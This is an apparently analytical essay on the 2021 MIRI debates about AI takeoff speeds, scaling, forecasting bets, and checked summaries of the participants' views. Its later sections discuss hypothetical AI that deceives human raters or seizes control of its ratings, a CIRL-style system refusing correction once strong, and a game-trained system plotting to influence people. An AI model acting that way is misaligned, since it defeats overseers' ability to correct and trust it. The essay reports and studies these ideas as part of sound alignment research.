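Christiano expected gradual progress, with AI becoming a little more useful each year in one field after another and companies investing more as it earned more. He thought that by the time an AI could transform the world, a huge industry would have spent years improving slightly weaker versions. He did not think GPT-3 lacked any "core of generality", so he expected its successors to need only greater size and routine adjustments.

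Yudkowsky argued that AI could advance very quickly. He thought AGI would take at least one more big idea, perhaps two to four, and that whoever found the last one might go from a prototype of little economic value to a system that could end the world, with no economic boom in between. He did not claim to know when this would happen.

The gradual view still allows for very rapid change at the end. Christiano gave an example in which human researchers double the output of AI systems every year until AI takes over the research. The next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. If the times kept halving, all the remaining doublings would fit within a year, since 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months. He offered this as part of the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. He objected only to the idea that AI would reach such speeds without a period of slower growth first.

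Christiano's essay contains a test for telling the two views apart. On the gradual view, world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins, because in a growing economy any year of doubling also falls within a four-year period of doubling. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano estimated that the world economy was growing at 3–4% a year in 2021, which doubles it about every twenty years.

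Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no such four-year doubling would come first. In his *mainline*, the specific scenario he thought most likely, growth stays at about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds.

### Trends and sudden inventions

Christiano's evidence came from the history of technology. He thought extrapolating trends worked so much better than other kinds of forecasting that he first judged any prediction by whether it extrapolated a trend and how far ahead it looked. In his reading of history, big jumps happen in fields where few people are working. Once a field attracts money and talent, people find the easy improvements, and progress then comes from many small steps. Hanson had taken a similar position in 2008. The blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected AI to arrive like the Industrial Revolution,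 with each invention preparing the way for the next over decades.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He did not recall anyone in the field announcing a year earlier that they were about to take on the professionals. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed this on 21 September, Christiano tried to measure the jump using Elo, a rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. DeepMind had rated a later version of its program about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012. At the earlier pace of roughly 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano deducted something for extra hardware and for the inflation of ratings by self-play. He had first estimated that morning that the program was five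 years ahead, then raised this to between seven and nine, and later added a note that his best guess was ten.

Christiano's reasoning thus led him to a number twice as bad for his case as the one he had started with, and the transcript shows every step. The concession was compatible with his view, which predicts leaps when a large laboratory enters a field of lone programmers, as DeepMind had done with Go. Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the measure in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano replied that his graph of the earlier trend dated from 2014.

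Yudkowsky thought AGI might come from an equally neglected area. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a *secret*, something knowable that few people have noticed. He argued that Christiano could be right only if there were no secrets left on the path to AGI, so that nobody could spend $1 billion on the key approach before someone else had spent $100 million on it. He thought this would be true in a world of sensible investors, but he took the lack of ready vaccine factories when Covid-19 appeared as a sign that the real world was different. Christiano agreed that the deciding factor was how crowded the field was. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

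Yudkowsky also asked Christiano whether he was on record as expecting AlphaGo to win, and Christiano went to search his old comments. That evening, Shulman said he had bet on AlphaGo against Lee, largely because of the earlier trend in Go programs and DeepMind's enormous increase in spending. This was the kind of evidence Yudkowsky had asked for, though one won bet is modest evidence for a method.

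### Whether early versions have small effects

In his essay, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that the slightly worse AI would exist but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. He pointed out that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans and less than 10% of the impact, and that no one had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

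Yudkowsky took his clearest mechanism from nuclear physics. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If every thousand neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies out, and if they lead to 1,001, it grows. After ten thousand generations, a million neutrons would dwindle to about 45 in the first case and grow to about 22 billion in the second. A small, smooth change in the design produces entirely different behaviour, and Yudkowsky expected self-improving AIs to cross a similar threshold.

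Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers once it was about as fast as they were, when doubling its own ability would still take about a year. He asked why this would happen only once a doubling took ten seconds. Reactor physics partly supports him. A reactor just past criticality needs about 700 generations to double its neutrons, and doubles them faster only as its builders push it further past that point. The comparison shows that growth can begin abruptly, but its later speed depends on quantities that nobody had measured for AI.

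Christiano suggested considering how long any given AI would take to "foom" (the runaway self-improvement of the 2008 debate) without help, and guessed that this time might halve every year. At that rate, thirteen years would separate an AI that needed two years from one that needed two hours, so the slower AI would finish long before anyone could build the faster one. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 would not foom even if it had a billion times longer. Cotra then found a better way to state the disagreement. She suggested that both men thought the time was infinite for weak systems, but that Yudkowsky expected it to drop to a small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then keep falling. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement. They could now compare their predictions of the same quantity, although they could not measure it. Christiano thought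 that building a system that could foom slowly would be a big engineering project, and that nobody was attempting it because the result would be too slow to be useful.

Both sides also claimed the Wright brothers' aeroplane as evidence. Yudkowsky saw a sudden change, since earlier machines did not fly and the Wright Flyer did, while Christiano thought the Flyer mattered little until people had spent decades improving it. When they returned to the example with Cotra on 22 September, she pointed out that the two men placed AI at different moments in the story. Yudkowsky was comparing the first flight, at Kitty Hawk, to the future arrival of AGI. Christiano was comparing it to something like AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, so in his view the decades of improvement had already begun. Cotra added that Christiano expected smooth progress only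 in measures that many people work hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, and not in ones that almost nobody works on, such as the height flown. The two sides therefore could not settle the debate with the history of aviation until they agreed on which point in it corresponded to the present.

Christiano considered the atomic bomb the nearest precedent for what Yudkowsky expected, and the outer limit of what was plausible. Shulman cited the research group AI Impacts, which had searched the history of technology for sudden jumps and found nuclear weapons to be an extreme case. Bensinger asked what the sizes of ships and bridges could reveal about whether a powerful, undiscovered algorithm exists. Shulman answered that people have explored a vast number of ideas, including in computer science, and very few have brought a huge gain on their own. He already expected progress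 to speed up wildly once AI began to improve AI, and he thought that expecting an unprecedented leap in algorithms at the same moment added a "separate, additional miracle". Bensinger's objection works against the examples of ships and bridges, but much less well against the record of computer science.

### Regulation and the economy

Yudkowsky also expected no boom before the end for another reason: he thought governments and companies would refuse most of what early AI offered. He said that a self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is almost worthless economically, although a sensible civilisation would build new cities with fenced roads for it.

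Shulman and Yudkowsky argued about this on 21 September. Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector. He said manufacturing was worth trillions of dollars, and the law already allowed robotic factories. Warehouses faced little regulation, and software companies' internal work faced almost none. Even in medicine, a licensed doctor could pass on a machine's advice and treat more patients.

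Yudkowsky said that in early 2020 this style of reasoning would have led him to predict that some country would rapidly build vaccine factories well before regulators approved the vaccines. He compared Shulman's list to a recipe that "doesn't say how many teaspoons of disaster to add". Shulman replied that historical growth figures already include a normal rate of blunders, so extrapolating from them already accounts for disasters. He also reported that he had lost an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic and won one that vaccines would arrive with unprecedented speed.

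### What the evolution of intelligence shows

Yudkowsky considered humans the most important case of a sudden jump. Natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, yet humans gained many abilities at once that chimpanzees lack. He concluded that a small change in the design of a mind can produce very broad ability. Christiano replied in his essay that evolution did not select animals for usefulness, whereas engineers will be trying to build useful AI, so they will find general intelligence early, while it is still weak. Yudkowsky thought this might well be true, but that it fell far short of showing that a four-year boom would follow.

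On 21 September Cotra asked Yudkowsky how his view would change if humans differed from chimpanzees mainly in brain size. He answered that this would be "a pretty different world" and would affect his views on takeoff. He had written that evolution would have produced humans sooner if size were enough, and Cotra asked whether anyone had done the calculation. He had none to hand, but argued that dinosaurs never became intelligent even though a bigger brain would have been a relatively small burden on such large bodies. He added that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. Christiano thought that brain size, or the number of neurons, probably was the main difference between chimpanzees and humans.

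Cotra asked about the step from chimpanzees to humans, but Yudkowsky explained why primates had outpaced dinosaurs and elephants. Three quarters of an hour into the argument, she pasted in her original question, and he apologised. He was very sure that brains had acquired better algorithms since the dinosaurs. He also expected many such improvements between chimpanzees and humans, but was less sure of that. The distinction matters for AI. The next day Cotra asked why, if the decisive innovation came so early in evolution, its counterpart in AI should lie in the future, when it might have been the invention of neural networks or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. When she pressed a similar point later, Yudkowsky answered that the Wright Flyer could break with the past without containing a new kind of steel. His answer defends the possibility of a sudden break, but not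 his expectation that AGI needs another big idea.

Shulman compared brain mass and neuron counts across species. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 76, but the monkey has more than three times as many neurons in its cerebral cortex. Brain mass grows with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6 in rodents and about 1.1 in primates, so a rodent with ten times the neurons needs a brain about 40 times as heavy, and a primate one about 13 times as heavy. Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, but 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which seems to control the trunk, and the human cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's. Yudkowsky's elephant example is therefore a poor test of whether more neurons bring more intelligence. Shulman leaned towards Christiano's explanation but said that the evidence did not cleanly establish it.

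### What scaling had shown by 2021

GPT-3 had roughly the same design as GPT-2, but it cost about a hundred times as much to train and was much better. OpenAI researchers had published *scaling laws*, curves that relate a model's errors to its size and the computation used to train it. Cotra pointed out that this work came before GPT-3 and had correctly predicted its performance. Yudkowsky acknowledged that GPT-3 was "noticeable evidence" for Christiano, whose view had predicted it more narrowly than his own.

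But he warned that someone who always bets on a trend will collect many small wins and then suffer a large loss. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. Home computers became much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020, and people kept the graph looking smooth by changing what it measured. Shulman said that the scaling laws had held while computation grew by eight or nine factors of ten, which made him confident about the next couple but not about ten more. Yudkowsky also thought the trend was more likely to break by GPT-6 than by GPT-4, so they expected much the same thing for the next few years.

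They did find one difference, over how closely people's impressions of new models would follow benchmarks (standard tests of ability). GPT-3 had cost about $12 million to train, and Yudkowsky supposed that someone would spend ten times as much on GPT-4 two years later. He guessed that better algorithms would quadruple the value of each dollar, for a total gain of 40x. Shulman cited an OpenAI estimate that the computation needed for a given result halves every 16 months, which gives a factor of 2.8 over 24 months, and Yudkowsky lowered his total to 30x. Yudkowsky would not be very surprised if GPT-4 followed the trend on benchmarks and yet seemed hardly smarter than GPT-3 in conversation. Shulman noted that people's impressions of these models had closely followed the benchmarks so far, and he expected that to continue. Cotra later suggested betting on how sensible people would find new language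 models, but Yudkowsky thought this would be too hard to measure.

### The search for a bet

Christiano proposed betting in response to a complaint from Yudkowsky, who had written that people who accept arguments like Christiano's are "caught flatfooted" by events such as AlphaGo and GPT-3. Christiano replied that anyone who says this should be able to name a future event that will surprise those people. He offered to bet on the value of programming assistants, the size of industries, benchmark scores or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose. A bet makes both people commit to a prediction before they know the outcome. Looking for one is useful even if nobody ever pays, because each person has to work out what the other's theory implies.

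Christiano and Yudkowsky began with Codex. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or made a massive leap within two. He tentatively offered to take the side of "literally anything else". Christiano declined because he would be no more surprised than Yudkowsky if the product flopped. Only a large jump in value would count against Christiano's view, and Yudkowsky did not firmly predict one.

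Yudkowsky then predicted that, in general, AI systems would take less and less time to go from first managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. Christiano was delighted and suggested a bet on how long AI would take to go from the level of a median high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They did later record different odds about the Olympiad. Yudkowsky worried that someone would collect data on how quickly AI had passed through the human range before, and that both men would then extend the same line and each claim it as his own theory. He thought some trends would break upwards but could not say which, just as he could not have named Go in 2015. Cotra proposed choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on whether more than a certain number would beat their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted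 that he and Christiano could settle on what counted as a break.

Shah's explanation for their difficulty was the simplest: Yudkowsky expected a new driver of impact, general intelligence, to switch on suddenly at some point, and the two sides agreed on basically everything before then. An event is evidence for one theory over another only if the theories give it different probabilities. If both sides gave something an 80% chance, its happening would not favor either theory. They also both started their near-term forecasts from the trends that *superforecasters* (people with the best records in forecasting contests) would use.

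Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for evidence that would distinguish the world Christiano expected, the "Paulverse", from the one Yudkowsky expected, the "Eliezerverse". Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would begin to look like Christiano's world. He thought spending of $10 trillion was perhaps twenty times more likely in that world than in his own, so seeing it would move an undecided observer from 50% to about 95% in Christiano's favour. After Christiano's guess about one quantity influenced Yudkowsky's, they began hiding their numbers behind Discord's spoiler tags until both had answered.

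These signs could prove Christiano right years in advance, but could prove Yudkowsky right only around the end of the world. On 22 September Yudkowsky looked for a sign that might favour him earlier and suggested a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that such a proof would come before a sustained period of 7% annual world economic growth. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 65% if the end was far off and 40% if it was about five years away. Two days later Christiano said the proof would not surprise him much after all, so it was a weak test.

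They made the most progress that same day. Christiano had said that within a few years he would be very surprised by any clever idea that helped more than a fourfold increase in computation. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. Christiano looked up the original paper and found gains of about a hundredfold for English-to-German translation and tenfold for English-to-French. He said that this surprised him and counted against his view, though he expected such gains to become rarer as the field grew. He then said that if DeepMind matched Google Brain's translation system the next year with a tenth of the computation, it would be "a significant strike against Paul".

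Yudkowsky tested the commitment on an imaginary DeepMind announcement to find out in advance what excuses Christiano might make. They found practical obstacles, such as that companies seldom pay to rerun an old method for comparison. Even so, they had gone from offering to bet on anything to naming a number, a task and a date. In October they were still trading evidence. Yudkowsky posted one item as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. He then suggested that EfficientZero, a system that reportedly learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, might refute Christiano's view of current AI.

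### An invented opponent and a live one

Cotra's own forecast was at stake in the debate. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimates when *transformative AI*, AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, will arrive. The report uses "biological anchors", comparisons with the computation that a brain performs or that evolution used to produce one, to estimate how much computation developers would need to train such an AI. It then estimates when they will be able to afford it. According to Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the report gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

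Yudkowsky attacked this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the fictional dialogue in Part Two, which MIRI dates to 19 October 2021. In scenes set from 1988 to 2020, a character called Eliezer argues with a series of people who forecast AGI from biology, the last of whom is called OpenPhil. Eliezer's main objection is that machines need not use resources as brains do. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when computers run on 20 watts. OpenPhil makes at least one good point, getting Eliezer to separate his claim that the method reveals very little about when AGI will arrive from his claim that the report's dates are too late.

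In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky argued that the report does not assume that developers will reach transformative AI with current machine-learning methods, and he quoted several of OpenPhil's lines in Yudkowsky's dialogue that suggest it does. He said that the report's estimate was a rough upper limit on how long AI would take, and that Yudkowsky had treated it as an attempt to pinpoint a date. About half of the essay is quotations, because Karnofsky wanted to avoid misrepresenting Yudkowsky in turn.

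Hans Moravec's forecast of strong AI comes up in both the dialogue and the live debate. The dialogue opens with an imaginary version of Moravec, a roboticist, predicting that strong AI will arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky had cited the forecast as a failure in the live debate four weeks before the dialogue's date. Christiano remembered a date of about 2030, and they found the passage within 15 minutes. Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to have the necessary computing power before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to have it by 2030. Yudkowsky said he had probably dismissed the later date as foolish when he first read the book, and complained that people could now pick whichever date looked better. Christiano granted that it made little sense to wait for the cheap computer. Readers of the debate can see what each man had to correct. In the dialogue, Moravec's only defense was the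 one Yudkowsky wrote for him, and Karnofsky argued separately, two months later, that Moravec's predictions look good in hindsight.

An invented opponent makes the dialogue easier to read, because it can follow one objection across three decades without crossed messages or interruptions. It also shows how Yudkowsky imagined the other side, which readers can compare with what real opponents said. In the live debate he often wrote replies for an "Imaginary Paul", who usually said that he too would follow the trend. When Shulman said that a sudden, huge improvement at programming or competition mathematics would point to the Eliezerverse, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have expected Christiano to accept a bet on that.

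## Summaries that the speakers checked

A transcript records what people typed, but not whether anyone understood it. The logs come closest to testing understanding when one person summarises another's view and the other corrects the summary. The strict form of this exercise is called an *ideological Turing test*, which someone passes by stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent accepts the statement as their own. A vegetarian could pass, without changing her mind, by writing a defence of eating meat that a cattle farmer would happily sign.

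### First attempts in September

Ngo was the first to try a summary, about eighty minutes into the opening session. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that doing mathematics, doing alignment research and taking over the world are fundamentally similar, so an AI that is very good at any of them will need deep patterns of goal-directed thought. He added that it is possible to beat humans at some of these tasks without such patterns, but that people overestimate how far. Yudkowsky replied that he was mostly concerned with what would happen first, using methods like those of 2021, and much less with what was possible in principle. Ngo changed "possible" to "plausible for ML techniques". The change matters because a critic could refute Ngo's first version by describing a safe mind, but to refute Yudkowsky's view, the critic would have to show that developers were likely to build that mind before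 a dangerous one.

After the break, Ngo asked for a summary of his own position. Yudkowsky doubted that he could give one "in a non-straw way", because he could not see why Ngo thought theorem proving would tell them much about alignment research. This admission prompted Ngo to explain a step he had left unstated. He saw alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem and had started with theorems because they made a clearer case. Yudkowsky did not then attempt the summary, and nine days later he turned down Soares's suggestion that he and Ngo paraphrase each other.

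On 8 September Ngo shared a written summary of both sides, in which Yudkowsky's view was that humanity's alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky commented that this was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". Ngo changed it to "will be very far from adequate", but Yudkowsky objected that "will" still made failure sound inevitable. He thought humanity was far from surviving on its present course, but that people could change course. Ngo added "on our current trajectory", and on 10 September Yudkowsky wrote "Yes." The revisions established that his prediction was conditional, which readers of his gloomier remarks could easily miss.

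Yudkowsky also gave Ngo a harder test on 8 September. Ngo had asked why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist about the plans it produced, and Yudkowsky asked him to predict the answer. Ngo guessed that people would train the system by rating its plans, so it might learn to write plans that earn good ratings instead of good plans. Yudkowsky restated this in his own terms, then asked Ngo to suppose that they had avoided the problem. In the transcript, Yudkowsky's own answer was that a plan is a path to an outcome, whatever produces it, so a non-consequentialist planner would be like "nonwet water". Ngo had named a plausible objection but not the one Yudkowsky had in mind. A prediction can expose a gap like this more easily than a summary can, because the person making it cannot repeat the other's phrases.

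### Shah's draft for the Alignment Newsletter

Shah wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarises alignment research for people who work in the field. On 6 November he emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate and asked them to check that he was not misrepresenting them. The log by Shah and Yudkowsky includes the draft and the replies.

Shah summarized Yudkowsky's argument in four steps. First, a pivotal act is necessary and would require consequentialist reasoning. Second, developers select AI systems for impressive results, which does not determine their goals. Third, most goals would lead an AI to seek survival and power. Fourth, none of the remedies people have suggested seems to prevent this.

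Yudkowsky's first objection was to the phrase "main argument". He asked people not to call anything his main argument unless he had, because he had tailored these answers to Ngo's questions and would have emphasised other things to someone else. In a note he added to the opening log the same day, he suggested replacing "Eliezer's main reply is" with "Eliezer replied that", which reports what the writer saw. Calling a reply his main one, he said, meant guessing his state of mind, often wrongly. In earlier years, he said, he had spent such conversations arguing that superintelligence was possible at all, but people now got stuck on other points.

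Shah accepted the change but said that readers still needed to know the argument's purpose. It could be one of several independent reasons for pessimism, in which case refuting it would barely change Yudkowsky's overall view. It could be his main reason, with emphases chosen for Ngo, in which case refuting it would change his view a lot. Or it could be something he seldom thought about that happened to come up. Yudkowsky did not answer in the log. He had good grounds for objecting to the label, but a search for cruxes depends on the answer to Shah's question, and he could have given one without ranking his arguments.

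Yudkowsky next corrected the conclusion, where Shah had written that we should expect a catastrophe unless we find a way to constrain the goals of an AI's plans. Yudkowsky said he did not think in those terms and did not go around ruling out large parts of the space of solutions. He suggested "by default" instead. Shah asked whether he should also change the earlier statement that selection does not constrain the goals, since something like it seemed crucial to the argument. Shah (2022) published the summary in January with the new conclusion and the earlier statement unchanged.

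Ngo mainly wanted to change the term "narrow AI". He had meant any system without enough intelligence and agency to destroy the world, including a general AI that only answers questions. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences too, and he did not think every general intelligence could destroy the world. Shah's summary also had him saying that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because people would carry out only the good plans. Ngo rejected this because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems destructively. Shah deleted the line and adopted Ngo's description of the systems. Without these corrections, readers would have thought Ngo trusted people much more than he did.

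The biggest change was to Yudkowsky's answer about using AI for alignment research. Shah's draft had him calling the idea plausible but unlikely to work, because systems built from shallow patterns would probably never get good enough. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible", and that any AI able to do such research would be dangerous because of the power of the work itself. In the published version, he says that an AI that helps enough to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous. The correction replaced a forecast about the limits of shallow systems with a claim about every system that succeeds, so a capable but shallow AI would refute the draft but would not be enough to refute the published version.

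To explain why he had written "plausible", Shah quoted a comment from the running notes that called the idea one of "the more plausible advance-specified miracles". He now supposed the comment had meant that the idea would still take a miracle. Ngo could not tell whether Yudkowsky was rejecting Ngo's argument or Shah's summary of it. Yudkowsky said he meant the argument and would not presume to judge the summary. The exchange shows how easily a correction can mix the complaint that a summary is inaccurate with the complaint that the view it describes is wrong.

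Yudkowsky also objected to Shah's summary of his view on AIs that write plans without carrying them out, which called this "an improvement, but not a big one". Yudkowsky said it was no significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough to save the world, and that if they were too weak to be dangerous, the AI might as well be a rock. Shah cut the phrase. But on 8 September Yudkowsky had told Ngo that a planner working on imaginary situations would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", and the day after the emails Soares said that having an AI only output plans did "very little (not nothing, but very little)". Shah's original wording was close to both remarks, so the correction is only weak evidence that Shah had misunderstood Yudkowsky.

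In the same issue, Shah summarised Christiano and Yudkowsky's first debate on takeoff. He thought they were mostly talking past each other, so he listed five ideas behind the sudden view and four behind the gradual one, and left out their attempts to answer each other. He believed all nine to some extent and was not sure either man would strongly disagree with any of them. Each item may be accurate, but a reader would struggle to tell from the list what the dispute was about.

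### Whether optimism depends on abstraction

Shah ended his draft by wishing the debate had focused on whether a limited AI could do better alignment research. Yudkowsky replied in the chat on 6 November with the general claim that optimism about AGI survives only because people describe AGI so abstractly. When asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, an optimist can imagine it supplying recipes for molecular factories, and then imagine it only giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. Anyone describing the AI concretely has to answer both questions about the same machine. If that machine outputs megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, it is obviously powerful, but obviously no human could check the instructions.

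Yudkowsky credited the habit of asking for examples to the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman once asked a class discussing "essential objects" whether a brick was one, and found that everybody had a different idea of what the term meant. Yudkowsky predicted that people who tried to describe a safe and useful AI would find each example either too weak or too dangerous, and would return to abstract descriptions.

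Shah denied that this explained his own optimism and said he had the same complaint about stories of doom, which were concrete about what a misaligned superintelligence would do but vague about how people had built it and why it was misaligned. He then gave three examples of AI assistants that would help with alignment. One would give understandable names to the parts of a neural network, another would rewrite the network as readable code, and a third would search for inputs that made a system behave badly, which researchers could use to test or retrain it.

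Shah had also mentioned help with reviewing the literature, and Yudkowsky replied that if this could save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on it. He said he had plenty of ideas like Shah's three, and if someone could test sixty of them, perhaps three would work. But he thought seeing inside a network would only give people better evidence that it was planning to kill everyone, not a way to stop it. Shah pointed out that his third example was a way of changing the system. Yudkowsky classed it with the other "clever tricks" for training, which he had always expected people to try but never expected to be enough.

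The thesis explained Shah's optimism poorly, since he gave examples that a programmer could start work on and remained optimistic. But the demand for examples made the argument more productive. In less than forty minutes, the two speakers had distinguished AIs that hand over a complete solution from AIs that summarise papers and AIs that help people inspect networks. Shah said he meant the last kind, and both could see that they disagreed about how much such help would achieve because they disagreed about how hard alignment is.

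Shah then asked Yudkowsky for a concrete example of a disaster. Yudkowsky imagined a much larger version of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, trained on every video game, huge amounts of text and images, puzzles and robot tasks. In his scenario, the system works out that some of its problems involve the creatures that write the text, and it starts making plans to influence them, much as it learned to deal with the enemies in Super Mario Bros. Shah restated the step in his own words, Yudkowsky confirmed it, and they moved on. Tallinn, who was following along, said progress felt more tangible here than in the abstract discussion.

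But on 13 November, when Shah asked what misaligned goal this system would be pursuing, Yudkowsky could say only that it would be one that had roughly coincided with success in training. He thought it would be very hard to guess, just as nobody could have worked out what humans would be like from the fact that evolution selects for passing on genes. He offered to make up "some weird false specifics". Shah agreed that the lack of a good story did not make anyone safe, but the story still lacked detail in the part Shah had complained about a week earlier.

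### Corrigibility and the ideological Turing test

In the discussion of 6 November, Shah suggested that an AI might behave well on dangerous tasks if it were first trained on tasks where it was too weak to do damage, such as answering emails, with people rating the answers. Yudkowsky replied that a pivotal act would be utterly unlike those tasks, and that he expected the AI's skill at reaching goals to carry over, but not its corrigibility. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either safety or disaster. He said nobody would accept that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones.

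Shah offered *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) as a possible counterexample. In this design, an AI tries to satisfy human preferences that it doesn't know and has to learn about by watching people. While it is unsure, it has reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible actions. Yudkowsky answered that it stops deferring once it thinks it has learned enough. Nobody can then correct it if it has learned the wrong preferences, which he saw as the only case where it needed to be corrigible. Soares rephrased the point for Shah, saying that corrigibility is meant to let people survive if their first attempt at building the system goes wrong.

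Shah realised that he had been using the word "corrigible" differently. The next morning he posted a summary of the discussion, distinguishing an AI that helps people survive their mistakes from one that gradually works out what is good. Soares was not confident that they now understood each other, so he offered what he called checksums, statements that Shah should agree with if he had the right concept. One was that a CIRL system is not corrigible, because it refuses corrections when it is "old and strong". Shah agreed with them, though he found the third rather vague.

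They then discussed what MIRI had been trying to find out in a 2015 paper on corrigibility. Shah said the aim was to check whether corrigibility could be compatible with maximising expected utility. Soares answered "More like" and gave a longer account of the tension between the two. Shah tried again, suggesting that MIRI had set out to show that the tension ran deep. Soares said that MIRI had instead hoped to show that the tension was superficial, but had not managed to. Shah remarked that this sounded like his first version and asked why Soares had not accepted it. Soares replied that the phrasing felt foreign to him. He granted that Shah might have meant the same thing, but could not tell whether the unfamiliar words hid an important difference.

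Soares's candid answer shows the main weakness of the method. A speaker may reject an accurate summary because it uses someone else's concepts, and the person summarising cannot easily distinguish this from a real correction. Acceptance can also mislead. Yudkowsky had let "It is the plan itself that is risky" stand in Shah's draft, and Shah discovered only after the session of 7 November that he had misread the idea behind it. He had thought Yudkowsky meant that any plan for building molecular machines would be dangerous, whoever wrote it. Yudkowsky meant that reading a plan gives little protection, because a misaligned superintelligence would choose one that looked convincing and still killed everyone. Shah found the mistake by asking a new question, whether a more intelligent human could write a plan to help aliens on the aliens' own terms. Soares and Yudkowsky both said that such a human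 could but would not want to.

That same day, Soares gave Shah an explicit ideological Turing test. He asked Shah to explain, as Soares or Yudkowsky would, what remained difficult once someone had decided that an AI should work out what people really want. Shah answered within fifteen minutes that the main problem is getting the AI to care about that aim. Developers cannot train on it directly, he wrote, and even if they could, the AI might learn to want something else that coincided with it during training. They would also be racing competitors, with very little time and with networks they could not read. Soares called this "Passable" but noted one omission, that a mistake on the first real try tends to kill you.

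Passing the test did not bring Shah closer to agreement. Minutes later he said he could usually accept each point as something people would have to solve to guarantee safety, but could not see why failing to solve it meant near-certain death. The test made it less likely that he was simply missing the argument, and made the disagreement about confidence easier to see.

Nobody gave Yudkowsky the same test on Shah's views. Yudkowsky did describe the optimists that day, as living in a "Murphy-free fantasy world" where rockets explode only if someone has made an unusual mistake. Soares stepped in to say that the optimists actually thought it was not obvious this would be one of the cases where early hopes fail. Shah later said that Yudkowsky did not seem very clear about Shah's beliefs, but that this was natural because Shah had been the one asking questions. Readers can therefore learn far more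 from the checked summaries about how well others understood Yudkowsky than about how well he understood them.

### Why capabilities might generalise further than alignment

Soares had already given a reason to expect the difference. Some patterns of thought are useful in almost every field, so nearly every training problem pushes an AI towards them. The values people want it to have are not built into the problems this way, have no simple boundary, and are much further from what the training rewards. Shah replied that internet text contains a great deal about human values, and that training on people's ratings is not very far from those values. On 13 November he added that a system that already understood human concepts might only need to connect them to its goals in the right way. Neither had an experiment to cite. Yudkowsky hoped that the research group Redwood Research might provide one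 by training a model to avoid violence in its writing and then finding out what it had actually learned to avoid.

The same session shows how much work checking can take. Yudkowsky argued that a language model able to predict human writing about science must contain something that does science, just as a model that predicts text about multiplication must contain something that multiplies. Shah then lost track of whether "prediction" meant guessing the next words of a text, which is what the training rewards, or forecasting how the world will behave, which is what scientists do. Yudkowsky said that his example involved both. Shah asked which meaning applied in one particular sentence and learned that his original reading had been right.

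Shah finally said that Yudkowsky kept showing that a capable AI could destroy the world if it had a bad goal, whereas Shah was asking why it would have one. He listed four possible reasons and asked whether they were Yudkowsky's. The first was that few possible goals are good. The second was that people are likely to give wrong feedback, and even small errors could be fatal. The third was that many bad goals would earn good ratings until the AI was strong enough to act on them. The fourth was that humans, the one known example of such an intelligence, do not pursue what evolution selected them for.

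Yudkowsky was unhappy about leaving a major question unanswered and later wrote a reply with two groups of reasons. The first concerned evolution. People built Moon rockets without caring about maximising their genetic fitness, so their abilities had carried over to new situations much better than their alignment with what evolution rewarded. The second concerned feedback. Even an AI aimed perfectly at getting high ratings would be lethal, because human raters make systematic mistakes and the AI would learn that deceiving them or seizing control of the ratings also works.

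Shah had named both groups before Yudkowsky wrote them down, which is better evidence of understanding than an approved paraphrase. The answer explains how an AI could come to have bad goals more clearly than anything Yudkowsky had told Shah the week before. It does less to justify near-certainty, because human evolution is a single case and the argument about ratings assumes that the AI learns the raters' errors as accurately as their intentions.

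### Scott Alexander's digests

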